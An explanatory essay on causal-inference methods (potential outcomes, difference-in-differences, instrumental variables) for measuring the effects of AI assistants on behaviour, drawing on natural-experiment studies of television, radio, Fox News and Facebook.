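# Using natural experiments to measure how AI assistants change what people do

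## What does it mean for an AI assistant to cause a change in behaviour?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text, writes code or summarises search results at a person's request. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and others are built into office software, programming tools and search engines. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) describes a national survey in which 57 percent of US adults used such tools for at least one personal purpose. Whether the tools change what these people do is a question about cause and effect, which researchers can answer in two broad ways. They can run an experiment, giving an assistant to people chosen at random. Or they can look for a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' and users' control gives some people more access to the assistant than others. An outage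 can do this, and so can a release that reaches one country months before its neighbour.

The easiest comparison, between people who use an assistant and people who don't, is usually misleading. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 20,847 people from the spring of 2025. Of those who used AI at least daily, 32.0 percent had at least moderate depressive symptoms, against 25.9 percent of everyone else. The daily users already differed from everyone else in other ways, so the six-point gap can't simply be attributed to chatbots. They were more often men (61.5 percent against 48.5), much less often over 64 (7.2 percent against 21.6), and nearly twice as likely to have a household income of $100,000 or more. The association survived adjustment for these traits and several others, but researchers can adjust only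 for traits that a survey recorded, and this one did not record earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Low mood may also lead people to use AI, since someone who sleeps badly and sees few friends has more reason to open a chatbot at night. Perlis and colleagues accept that their results fit this explanation equally well.

### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Statisticians define this effect using potential outcomes. For a person $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome if that person uses the assistant over some period, and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome if they go without it over the same period. The effect of use on that person is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe both outcomes. If Anna uses ChatGPT this month, we can't observe what she would have done this month without it. Researchers therefore generally can't measure individual effects, so they estimate averages instead.

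Suppose six office workers write reports, and we could somehow know how many each would finish in a week with and without an AI assistant.

| Worker | Without, $Y(0)$ | With, $Y(1)$ | Effect | Uses it? | What a researcher observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 10 | 1 | Yes | 10 |
| Ben | 8 | 10 | 2 | Yes | 10 |
| Carl | 7 | 7 | 0 | Yes | 7 |
| Dina | 6 | 7 | 1 | No | 6 |
| Emil | 4 | 7 | 3 | No | 4 |
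| Fay | 5 | 7 | 2 | No | 5 |

The users average 9 reports and the non-users 5, so the raw gap is 4. Yet the assistant adds only 1 report a week, on average, for the people who use it. The other 3 come from the fact that Anna, Ben and Carl are faster workers with or without help. Writing $D=1$ for users and $D=0$ for non-users, and $E$ for an average, the split is

$$
\underbrace{E[Y \mid D=1] - E[Y \mid D=0]}_{\text{raw gap: } 9-5=4}
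= \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid D=1]}_{\text{effect on users: } 9-8=1}
+ \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid D=1] - E[Y(0) \mid D=0]}_{\text{selection: } 8-5=3}
$$

Selection is the difference in outcomes that would exist between users and non-users even without the assistant. It need not be small. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that without randomisation it can be arbitrarily large. Random assignment removes it because a coin toss takes no account of how fast anyone works, so the two groups have the same $Y(0)$ on average. (With six workers the toss could still come out badly. With six thousand it hardly can.)

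Even in this small example, "the effect" is ambiguous. It is 1 for the people who use the assistant, 2 for the people who don't, and 1.5 for all six. A firm deciding whether to push the tool on its reluctant staff needs to know the effect on non-users, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

Selection is sometimes visible in data from before the assistant existed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers in the winter of 2023–24 and linked their answers to official earnings records. Within the same occupation, workers who had used ChatGPT on the job were already earning slightly more before it arrived. Anyone who compared the two groups' pay afterwards would have wrongly attributed this existing difference to ChatGPT.

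### Access, use, version, population

Even after selection is accounted for, people who ask how an assistant affects its users may mean any of four questions.

One question is how access to an assistant changes behaviour. For example, a company buys licences for its staff, some of whom never log in, and wants to know what the purchase did overall. It needs the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of access on everyone who receives it, whether or not they use the assistant. Access can affect even people who never use it. For instance, a student who knows that help is available may start an essay a day later.

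Measuring the effect of using an assistant is a different and harder problem, because people decide for themselves whether to use what they have. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2021), explaining that year's economics prize, credits Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens with working out what researchers can learn from a natural experiment when they can neither force people into a programme nor keep them out of it. Under conditions that they must defend in each study, researchers can estimate the average effect on compliers, the people whose use changes because of the event. This is called the local average treatment effect, and it is "local" because it covers only compliers. Suppose a university gives its students a free assistant. Students who were already paying for one carry on as before, and students who dislike assistants ignore the offer. The estimate therefore describes only the students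 who started using an assistant because of the free offer.

The question may instead be how one version of an assistant changes behaviour compared with another. When a company replaces its model overnight, the change in users' behaviour measures the effect of the new model relative to the old one. Because everyone in this comparison has an assistant, it doesn't measure how having an assistant changes behaviour.

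The last effect is that of a whole population having the assistant, which can differ from the other three even in sign. If one job applicant in a hundred has a tool that writes excellent cover letters, that applicant gets more interviews. If all hundred have it, the number of interviews stays the same and employers stop reading cover letters. This is called interference, which means that one person's outcome depends on whether other people have the treatment. Because of it, people who never use an assistant are a poor guide to what a world without assistants would be like. Parikh and colleagues point out that in health care, a patient who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurance claim or a place in the emergency queue that an algorithm decided. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) notes that once such spillovers exist, many different combinations of direct effect and spillover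 produce the same observed gap.

### Access against use at Alibaba

An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba shows that the effect of having access to an assistant can differ greatly from the effect of using it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 recently hired agents who answer customers' complaints by text chat on Taobao, the company's main shopping site. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could send with one click, edit or ignore. The other 3,045 agents worked as before.

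Of the agents with access to the assistant, 17.9 percent never used one of its suggestions in four weeks, and 6.2 percent used one in every chat. On an average day, an agent with access used the assistant in 28.7 percent of chats.

Access cut the time agents took to identify the customer's problem by 7.9 percent and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 percent. It raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The estimates for use are about four times as large, at 27.6 percent, 4.1 percent and 0.184 points. Both sets of estimates come from the same data, and the effect of use is essentially the effect of access divided by the increase in use that access caused. Both estimates were practically zero for whether customers came back with the same problem within three days.

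The right estimate depends on who is using it. A manager deciding whether to install the assistant should expect a gain of about 7.9 percent, because staff will still ignore it some of the time. The 27.6 percent figure needs more careful interpretation than it usually gets. It is the estimated gain for an agent who goes from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them. Few agents made that change, and the estimate assumes that the gain grows in proportion to use.

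The average also combines people whom the assistant affected in opposite ways. Access raised ratings by 0.812 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings beforehand, but lowered them by 0.283 among the top fifth. The weakest agents also used the assistant most, in 39.3 percent of chats, compared with 18.3 percent for the strongest. Comparing heavy and light users at Alibaba would therefore have compared weak agents with strong ones and understated the assistant's benefit. In Denmark, selection went in the opposite direction, so researchers could not apply one standard correction to both.

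Although the assignment was random, Ni and colleagues also compared agents with their own past using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated group over the same period. Among agents with the assistant, the average time to identify a problem fell from 41.18 seconds in the four weeks before to 38.61 in the four weeks after. That fall alone is weak evidence that the assistant helped, because the later period included the Lunar New Year holiday, when shopping and staffing are both unusual. Subtracting the change among the other agents removes any effect the holiday had on both groups. In a natural experiment, where nothing is randomised, the causal claim often depends entirely on this subtraction, which works only if the two groups would have changed equally without the assistant.

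The experiment provides little evidence on the population question. It included 15.6 percent of Taobao's official customer-service staff. Ni and colleagues state that agents worked independently and did not directly affect one another's performance. This is plausible over four weeks but less obviously true over years, when a company may change whom it hires and how many. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents on 20 February 2024, which left no comparison group.

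### Nine effects of one conversation

The Taobao assistant produced short suggestions that an agent could use or ignore. The treatment is harder to define when a chatbot holds a conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study of whether rudeness in political discussion lowers people's trust in democratic institutions. The researcher randomly assigns people to a polite chatbot or a rude one. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to the rude one. The therapist calms the exchange within a few messages, while the troll replies with an insult and the argument escalates. They had the same assignment but very different conversations, for reasons that probably also affect how they feel about democracy.

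If a researcher now sorts the transcripts by rudeness and compares people's attitudes, the comparison has the same selection problem as the example of the six office workers. This happens even though the experiment was randomised, because each person helped to write their own treatment. Fresh and Shin distinguish nine estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study tries to measure.

| Estimand | What it compares | Does randomly assigning the chatbot settle it? |
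|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Being placed with the rude or the polite chatbot | Yes |
| Opening message | A rude or a polite first message | Yes, if the researcher randomises that message itself |
| Policy | One system's whole way of responding against another's | Yes, if the system treats each person independently of the rest |
| Message | One reply or another at the same point in the same conversation | No |
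| Conversation | One entire transcript or another | No |
| Feature | More or less rudeness in the conversation | No |
| Dosage | More or less rudeness in total, added up over the turns | No |
| Message in context | One reply or another, among conversations of a similar kind so far | No |
| Average message | The same, averaged over all kinds of conversation | No |

The rows marked "No" fail for more than one reason. A reply late in a conversation depends on everything the person has typed up to then. The meaning of a sentence can also depend on what came before it, so "I understand your concern" can be sympathetic after a friendly exchange and sarcastic after a hostile one. A ruder conversation may also be longer and more personal, so even if someone could randomise entire transcripts, they couldn't separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of length.

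Two remedies partly solve this problem. A researcher can randomise the chatbot's next reply in the middle of a conversation, which makes it possible to answer the questions in the message rows at the points where replies are randomised. Or the researcher can estimate a local effect of rudeness among people whose conversations became ruder because of the assignment, a group that would include the troll but not the therapist. The second remedy assumes that the chatbot's instructions affect attitudes only through rudeness, which is hard to believe when they change its behaviour in many ways at once.

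Natural experiments such as outages, bans and model changes act on the whole system, so researchers can use them to estimate the effects in the rows about assignment and policy, but seldom those in the rows below. If a company replaces a flattering model with a blunter one and people start spending less time with it, the replacement caused the drop, provided nothing else changed that week. That the missing flattery caused it is a further claim. Fresh and Shin don't think researchers should give up on such claims, but they do think researchers should decide which quantity they want to estimate before designing the study. The effect of the whole system is often the one that matters to someone deciding whether to deploy it.

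### Why experiments on volunteers leave the question open

Laboratory and survey experiments avoid selection bias by assigning treatments at random, but the treatments are small. In the first of the four experiments in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Parikh and colleagues compare such experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory, which is informative about digestion but much less so about the effects of years of eating.

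The participants are also unusual, and so is their situation, because they have signed up for a study and been told what to talk about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared one openly persuasive conversation in a survey with eight weeks of ordinary use of a chatbot that covertly inserted its arguments. The survey conversation moved opinion about ten times as far (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034), partly because 40 percent of the people with the covertly persuasive chatbot never raised a subject that allowed it to introduce those arguments. Trials that give an assistant to new users also measure effects only on new adopters, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They instead paid 625 existing ChatGPT users to stop, but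 this meant recruiting people who would give up AI for $40 a week, who may not include those who depend on it most.

Longer trials with better samples would ease these problems, but they would not help measure effects that appear only when many people have the assistant at once. A few hundred volunteers scattered across a country cannot change how employers read applications, how teachers set homework or how many visitors a news site gets from search, but an event that reaches a whole city or country can. Parikh and colleagues suggest looking for times when a platform changes its safety filters or a government brings in new rules. Such events are not assigned at random, so the researcher has to argue in each case that the people they reached were comparable to the people they missed.

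## How did economists measure the effects of television, radio and social media?

Economists had to make similar arguments about television long before chatbots existed, because they couldn't assign channels to people at random. In a survey from 2000 and 2001, 37.5 percent of people who had recently watched Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2 percent of people who had not. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) that this gap could arise because the channel persuades its viewers or because Republicans prefer to watch it.

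Economists compared places where a channel was available with similar places where it was not, instead of comparing viewers with non-viewers. Availability is then an instrument, a variable that shifts use and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Economists call the instrument's effect on use the first stage and its effect on the outcome the reduced form. As in the Alibaba experiment, dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the effect of use among compliers, as long as the instrument affects the outcome only by changing use, a condition called the exclusion restriction. Access to television and radio was not assigned at random, so researchers had to find something that determined who could receive a channel but was otherwise unrelated to how people lived or voted.

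### Hills in the way of a signal

When nothing is in the way, the power of a broadcast signal falls with the square of the distance, so a village twice as far from the transmitter receives a quarter of the power. Hills weaken the signal further, because only some of it bends over a ridge and reaches the places behind. Engineers predict the total loss with a program called the Irregular Terrain Model, which uses the position and height of the transmitting and receiving antennas, the frequency of the signal and a digital map of elevations.

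On the logarithmic scale that engineers use (decibels), losses simply subtract. For one transmitter, the signal $S$ that reaches a village is roughly

$$
S = P - L_{\text{distance}} - L_{\text{terrain}}
$$

where $P$ is the transmitter's power. A researcher can run the program again as if every village had a clear line of sight, which gives the free-space signal $F = P - L_{\text{distance}}$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

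$$
S - F = -L_{\text{terrain}}
$$

Two villages with the same $F$ therefore differ in reception only because of the terrain and the curvature of the earth.

Researchers control for distance to the transmitter because station owners don't place transmitters at random. They put them near big cities, or in regions where they expect a friendly audience. Researchers also control for altitude, because mountain villages get better reception than villages in valleys but may also have different customs and incomes. Most of the remaining variation in reception comes from hills that happen to stand between the transmitter and the village. If two villages are both 40 kilometres from a transmitter and 600 metres above sea level, but one is behind a ridge, the ridge is unlikely to affect how much the villagers trust each other, except through what they can watch. It might also lengthen the road to the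 city, so a careful study controls for travel time as well.

The political scientist Robert Putnam had blamed television for the decline of clubs and associations in the United States. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) used a natural experiment in about 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java to test this claim. For each extra channel a village could receive, people spent 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, on top of an average of three hours. The village also had about 7 percent fewer social groups, and adults took part in about 4 percent fewer kinds of group. The share of people who said that others can generally be trusted was about 4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 25 percent.

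Putnam had also argued that weaker social ties lead to worse government. Olken could test this because every village in the survey was building a road with public money. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. Villages with better reception had lower attendance at the meetings that supervised the work, but no more money went missing there than in other villages.

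Dividing the reduced form by the first stage suggests that each extra minute of daily viewing or listening reduces the number of groups by 0.44 percent. Olken treats this estimate with caution because what people watch might discourage them from joining groups, regardless of how long they spend watching. The exclusion restriction would then fail for minutes of viewing, but the estimated effect of an extra channel would still be valid.

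The evidence from Java is limited because the terrain model predicted reception there too weakly to serve as an instrument. The main estimates instead compare nearby villages that reported different reception, controlling for geography and village characteristics. Olken applied the terrain model to national data, comparing subdistricts before and after private television arrived in the 1990s. When he isolated the effect of terrain, he estimated that each additional channel reduced the share of people who took part in any group by 8.0 percentage points. The number of types of organisation in each village hardly changed.

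Results can also depend on how exposure is measured. When Olken replaced villagers' own reports of reception in Java with reports from village heads, the effects on the number of groups and on viewing time both vanished. This suggests that the village heads' reports were a poor guide to what people could watch, since the heads had answered whether a channel could be received at all, not whether the picture was clear. Still, both measures were plausible, and the result holds with only one of them.

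In their 2011 paper *Media and Political Persuasion*, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared areas of Russia that could receive the television channel NTV with areas that could not. During the 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. They estimated that NTV lowered the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. Access to NTV was not random, so these estimates depend on how well the controls capture other differences between areas.

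During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the country's Tutsi minority. In the best-known study of this kind, *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the killing the station caused. RTLM had two transmitters, a strong one on a mountain in the north-west and a weak one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott used the terrain model to predict reception for every 90-metre square of the country, then calculated the share of each village that the station covered. The outcome was the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence in each of 1,065 villages.

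The strong transmitter stood in the political heartland of the extremists who founded the station, so simply comparing places near and far from it would mislead. Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for each village's distance to the transmitter, its altitude and how much the altitude varied within it. He also compared villages only with others in the same commune, the next administrative unit up. Going from no coverage to full coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69 percent. A more typical difference in coverage, of one standard deviation, raised it by 12 to 13 percent. Across the whole country, the effects add up to about 51,000 perpetrators, or a tenth of the total.

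To check whether places with good radio reception were more violent for some other reason, Yanagizawa-Drott ran the same analysis for Radio Rwanda, a government station whose broadcasts were much less extreme. Researchers call this a placebo test. Radio Rwanda's coverage had no detectable effect on violence, which is what we should expect if RTLM's content mattered and reception alone did not. Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had RTLM reception. These spillovers account for about 16,000 militia members, compared with 6,000 for the direct effect.

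There are no data on who listened to RTLM, and only 34 percent of households owned a radio, so the study measures the effect of living where the signal reached rather than of hearing the broadcasts. Prosecutions are an imperfect record of violence, although a separate household survey also found more deaths among the children of women in villages with better coverage.

Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a comment on an early version of the study, raises a different doubt. The political scientist Scott Straus held that radio messages mattered only within a wider context of violence, and the comment points out that a local average treatment effect can't disprove this. Every village in the data, with or without reception, was in a country where the government was organising mass murder. The comparison shows what RTLM added in that setting, and the same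 broadcasts in peacetime might have done much less.

### A new channel, town by town

Cable companies, like terrain, can determine who receives a channel. Fox News launched in October 1996 and had to persuade cable companies one by one to carry it. Their systems had room for a limited number of channels, and most towns had a single cable company. As a result, neighbouring towns got Fox News in different years for reasons that often had little to do with their politics. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had taken over one of the first companies to sign, carried it in 32.5 percent of its towns, compared with 7.5 percent for Adelphia, which signed late.

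DellaVigna and Kaplan collected voting records for 9,256 towns in 28 states. They used difference-in-differences to compare how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had received Fox News and towns that hadn't. Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on whether they compared towns within the same congressional district or the same county. They put the effect at about 200,000 votes nationally and 10,757 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537.

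The effect of Fox News was much smaller than that of NTV. This is plausible because Fox News competed with several other sources of news, while NTV was the only independent national channel. In the American data, the effect was also smaller in towns with more cable channels.

The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups of towns would have changed equally without Fox News. DellaVigna and Kaplan tested this by checking whether the towns that had Fox News by 2000 were already moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed. They found no significant difference in trends from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the placebo estimates were imprecise. They were 0.26 and −0.24 points, with standard errors of about the same size, and used fewer than half the towns. The tests could have missed a pre-existing drift of several tenths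 of a point, which is as large as the smaller estimates of the Fox News effect.

An earlier draft of the paper found no effect, so the result depended on some choice of data or method that changed between versions. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) later used a new dataset and confirmed the approximate size of the effect in 2000.

### How many viewers did Fox News persuade?

A shift of half a percentage point looks small, but most people in a town with Fox News did not watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of people exposed to a message, and not already acting as it urges, who change their behaviour because of it. In its simplest form, it is

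$$
f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}
$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of people who act as the message urges in places with and without it, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares exposed to it in those places, and $y_0$ is the share who would have acted that way anyway. The first fraction divides the reduced form by the first stage. The second fraction removes people the message couldn't persuade because they already agreed.

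Vote shares need a small correction, because a party's share depends on who else turns out. Let $r$ be the share of adults who would vote Republican without Fox News and $d$ the share who would vote Democratic. The rest stay at home. If a share $e$ of the town watches and the channel persuades a fraction $f$ of the viewers who would not have voted Republican, the Republican share of the two-party vote becomes

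$$
v = \frac{r + (1-r)ef}{r + d + (1-r-d)ef}
$$

The denominator is turnout, $t$. It rises because some of the persuaded viewers would otherwise have stayed at home. Taking the difference between towns with and without Fox News and solving for $f$ gives

$$
f = \frac{v_T - v_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{t_T\, t_C}{d}
$$

DellaVigna and Kaplan put turnout at 56.0 percent of adults in both kinds of town and the Democratic share of adults at 30.6 percent. The correction is then $0.560 \times 0.560 / 0.306$, or about 1.02, so it barely matters here. Within congressional districts, Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 points. It raised the share of people who recalled watching the channel in the past week by 12.71 points. The persuasion rate is therefore

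$$
f = 1.02 \times \frac{0.0042}{0.1271} \approx 0.034
$$

which means that Fox News persuaded about 3.4 percent of the viewers who were not already voting Republican. The answer changes a great deal with the definition of a viewer. A stricter measure counts only people whose viewing diaries show at least one full half-hour of Fox News in a week. Far fewer people meet this standard, so the same votes imply that each viewer was much easier to persuade.

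| Towns compared within the same | Rise in Republican share (points) | Rise in audience, recalled (points) | Persuasion rate | Rise in audience, diary (points) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | 0.42 | 12.71 | 3.4% | 3.71 | 11.6% |
| County | 0.69 | 8.60 | 8.3% | 2.51 | 28.3% |

The highest rate is eight times the lowest, mostly because some rates use viewing that people recorded in diaries and others use viewing they recalled. The recalled figures are also partly a guess, because the matched survey had recall data for too few people. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore scaled up the diary figures using the ratio between the two measures for CNN, a rival channel.

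The formula also assumes that Republicans were no more likely than others to watch. If they were more likely, fewer viewers were open to persuasion and the true rate is higher than the estimate. The formula further assumes that everyone who changed their vote had watched the channel. If viewers persuaded friends who never saw it, the estimate is too high.

Even so, the persuasion rate lets researchers compare very different studies. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated it for experiments in which campaigners urged randomly chosen people to vote. The rate was 26 percent for door-to-door canvassing in New Haven in 1998 and 4.5 percent for phone calls to young voters in 2000. Towns with Fox News had received it for up to four years by the 2000 election. On the more inclusive measure, its persuasion rate was closer to that of the phone calls than to that of the canvassing.

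### Facebook, campus by campus

Facebook had a staggered rollout, meaning that it reached different places on different dates. It started at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years, and opened to the general public in September 2006. Students usually joined in large numbers soon after it reached their college. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates when 775 colleges got Facebook with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health.

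Braghieri and colleagues compared how students' mental health changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how it changed at colleges where its availability did not change. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They estimate that this corresponds to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25 percent. The effects were stronger among students who had more reason to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. This fits the researchers' explanation that Facebook encouraged students to compare their lives unfavourably with others'.

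Facebook reached whole colleges at once, so the estimate also includes the effects students had on one another. Experiments that pay scattered volunteers to leave Facebook don't capture these effects, because the volunteers' friends still use it and the volunteers may lose touch with them.

The main threat is again that the parallel trends assumption fails. Facebook did not reach colleges in random order, and students' mental health at Harvard might have changed differently from that at a community college even without Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues allowed early and late colleges to follow different straight-line trends, and tried several newer estimators designed for staggered rollouts. They also compared students in the same college and survey wave who had had Facebook for different lengths of time. That comparison doesn't require colleges to share a trend, and it also found worse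 mental health with longer exposure. All of these results rely on students' self-reports.

The study's findings are harder to apply to social media today. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) stresses that the early site, known as thefacebook, had profiles and friends but lacked a feed of content and general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues accept that they can't measure the effects of features that came later. They still calculate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that the introduction of Facebook explains about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That figure deserves much less confidence than the 0.085, because it assumes that an effect measured on an early, simple product held for years of later use.

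### Channel numbers and market borders

Once nearly everyone has a channel, researchers can no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead studied Fox News using its position in the cable line-up, which varied from place to place. People who flip through channels are more likely to stop at a low number than a high one, so the position affects how much people watch even where everyone has the channel. Among viewers who watched more because of a lower channel number, an extra 2.5 minutes a week of Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points.

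These compliers are casual viewers, and the estimate may not describe devoted fans, who will find the channel at any number. The design also fails if cable companies gave Fox News lower numbers in places that were already turning conservative. Martin and Yurukoglu added to the earlier work by measuring how the effect changed over time. They found that the effect of Fox News on presidential elections grew between 2000 and 2008, because more people watched it and its coverage moved further to the right.

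Economists have also used the borders between media markets to measure the effects of campaign advertising. Broadcasters in the United States sell advertising by media market, a group of counties that receive the same local stations. Two neighbouring counties in different markets can therefore be alike in most respects but see very different numbers of campaign advertisements. In their 2018 paper *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared such counties in the presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in one side's advertising advantage raised its lead in the vote by about half a percentage point, while the total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout. The comparison would be misleading if campaigns also knocked on more doors where they advertised more. People who live near a border also talk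 to neighbours across it, which would make the two sides more alike and hide part of the effect.

### Why an assistant is harder to study than a broadcast

Broadcasting made all these studies easier. A single sender transmitted the same programme to everyone in range, so exposure to RTLM meant much the same thing in one village as in the next, and scholars could learn what was said from tapes of the broadcasts. People chose whether to tune in, but reception depended on hills and cable companies' contracts, which they didn't control. The outcomes, such as votes in a town or prosecutions in a village, had already been counted place by place, so researchers could compare a map of reception with a map of results without any help from the broadcaster.

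An assistant also has a single sender, the company that runs it, but each user receives something different. If two people in the same town ask a chatbot about an election, one might get a polling station's opening hours and the other might get help with an argument against a new tax. This makes even the persuasion rate hard to define, because the formula depends on which way the message pushes people and who was already doing what it urged. An assistant may push its users in many directions, so it could change many of their minds and still have no average effect on their votes.

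Geography also helps less with AI assistants. Terrain can weaken a broadcast signal, but anyone with an internet connection can open most assistants. Whether people use one depends mainly on their own interest, job and habits, so selection is hard to avoid. In towns without Fox News on cable, 2.6 percent of people still watched it for at least half an hour a week, perhaps by satellite, and its arrival on cable roughly doubled that figure. A similar event may change assistant use far less in a town where many people already use one.

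AI assistants also keep changing. Fox News took years to shift its coverage, and Facebook was recognisably the same site for much of its spread across colleges. But a company can change an assistant from one month to the next, and people may start using it for different things at the same time. An estimate that covers a year of use therefore averages over several versions of the assistant, some of which are no longer available when the results appear.

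Election results are still public, so researchers can use them to study the effects of assistants, as they did with earlier media. Many other behaviours that matter aren't publicly recorded. Governments don't track how long people in a town spend drafting letters or whom they ask for advice, and the companies that run the assistants hold the detailed logs of what people do with them.

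## What could replace signal strength as an instrument for AI use?

Hills don't block access to ChatGPT the way they can block a broadcast signal, so researchers need another factor that makes some people more likely to use an assistant. They have tried households' past browsing habits, the languages people speak at home and employers' policies on chatbots. All of these predict who uses an assistant, but it is much harder to argue that they are connected to the outcome only through AI use. Even a slight connection by another route can cause a large error in the estimated effect.

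### Dividing one effect by another

Suppose a phone company offers some of its customers a free subscription to an assistant. Let $Z=1$ for customers who get the offer and $Z=0$ for the rest. Let $D=1$ for people who use the assistant, and let $Y$ be the outcome. The Wald estimate, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is

$$
\text{Wald estimate} = \frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[D \mid Z=1] - E[D \mid Z=0]} = \frac{\text{reduced form}}{\text{first stage}}
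$$

A healthcare trial in *Directional AI Advice* (2026) uses this division, as the Alibaba experiment does. Researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, and 17.1 percent of them used it. The estimated effects of use are therefore about five times the effects of access. Using the chatbot raised a patient's chance of having a diagnostic test by 16.1 percentage points and lowered the chance of a return visit within two weeks by 7 points.

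The division gives the average effect among compliers only if three conditions hold besides the exclusion restriction. The offer must change use (relevance). It must be as good as random, so that people with and without it are alike in other respects (independence). And it must not discourage anyone from using the assistant, though it may have no effect on some people (monotonicity).

To see why these conditions are enough, let $D(1)$ and $D(0)$ record whether a person would use the assistant with and without the offer. Independence and exclusion together imply that

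$$
\text{reduced form} = E\big[(Y(1)-Y(0)) \times (D(1)-D(0))\big]
$$

For compliers, $D(1)-D(0)$ equals 1. It equals 0 for people who would use the assistant either way and for people who never would, so both groups drop out. Monotonicity rules out anyone for whom it equals −1. The reduced form is therefore the share of compliers times their average effect, and the first stage is the share of compliers, so dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives the average effect for compliers.

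A manager who pushes a chatbot hard may put some people off it, which would violate monotonicity. Suppose 30 percent of staff start using it because of the push and gain 2 units each, while 10 percent stop out of irritation and each lose the 6 units they used to gain. The reduced form is $0.3 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 6 = 0$. A researcher would conclude that the chatbot has no effect, even though everyone who uses it benefits.

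Exclusion causes most of the problems because no data can confirm it. Random assignment guarantees independence but not exclusion. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that access to the assistant in the Alibaba experiment could affect agents even when they don't use its suggestions. For example, an agent might learn something from a suggestion but type their own reply.

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Let $\beta$ be the true effect of use, $\pi$ the first stage and $\gamma$ the instrument's direct effect on the outcome. If the effect is the same for everyone, then

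$$
\frac{\text{reduced form}}{\text{first stage}} = \frac{\beta\pi + \gamma}{\pi} = \beta + \frac{\gamma}{\pi}
$$

The bias is the direct effect divided by the first stage. Suppose an offer raises use by 10 percentage points and the outcome by 0.5. The estimate is $0.5/0.10 = 5$. If 0.1 of that 0.5 came directly from the offer rather than through use, the bias is $0.1/0.10 = 1$. If the offer had raised use by 50 points, the same direct effect would have added only 0.2 to the estimate.

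### Weak instruments

Economists call an instrument weak when its effect on use is small compared with the noise in the data. Besides magnifying direct effects, a weak instrument pulls the estimate towards the simple comparison of users with non-users. Even a meaningless instrument, such as the last digit of a phone number, will correlate slightly with use by chance in any finite sample, and the users it picks out will still differ from non-users in the usual ways. In 1995 John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker demonstrated the problem with a famous study that used people's quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling. When they replaced the real birth quarters with random numbers, the estimates and their standard errors looked much the same.

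The usual check is the F-statistic, which for a single instrument is the first-stage coefficient divided by its standard error, squared. Douglas Staiger and James Stock suggested in 1997 that it should be at least 10. David Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that this is too lax, and that with one instrument the ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is fully reliable only when F is above about 105. A researcher who only wants to know whether the effect is zero can avoid the problem by testing whether the instrument changed the outcome, which doesn't require dividing by the first stage.

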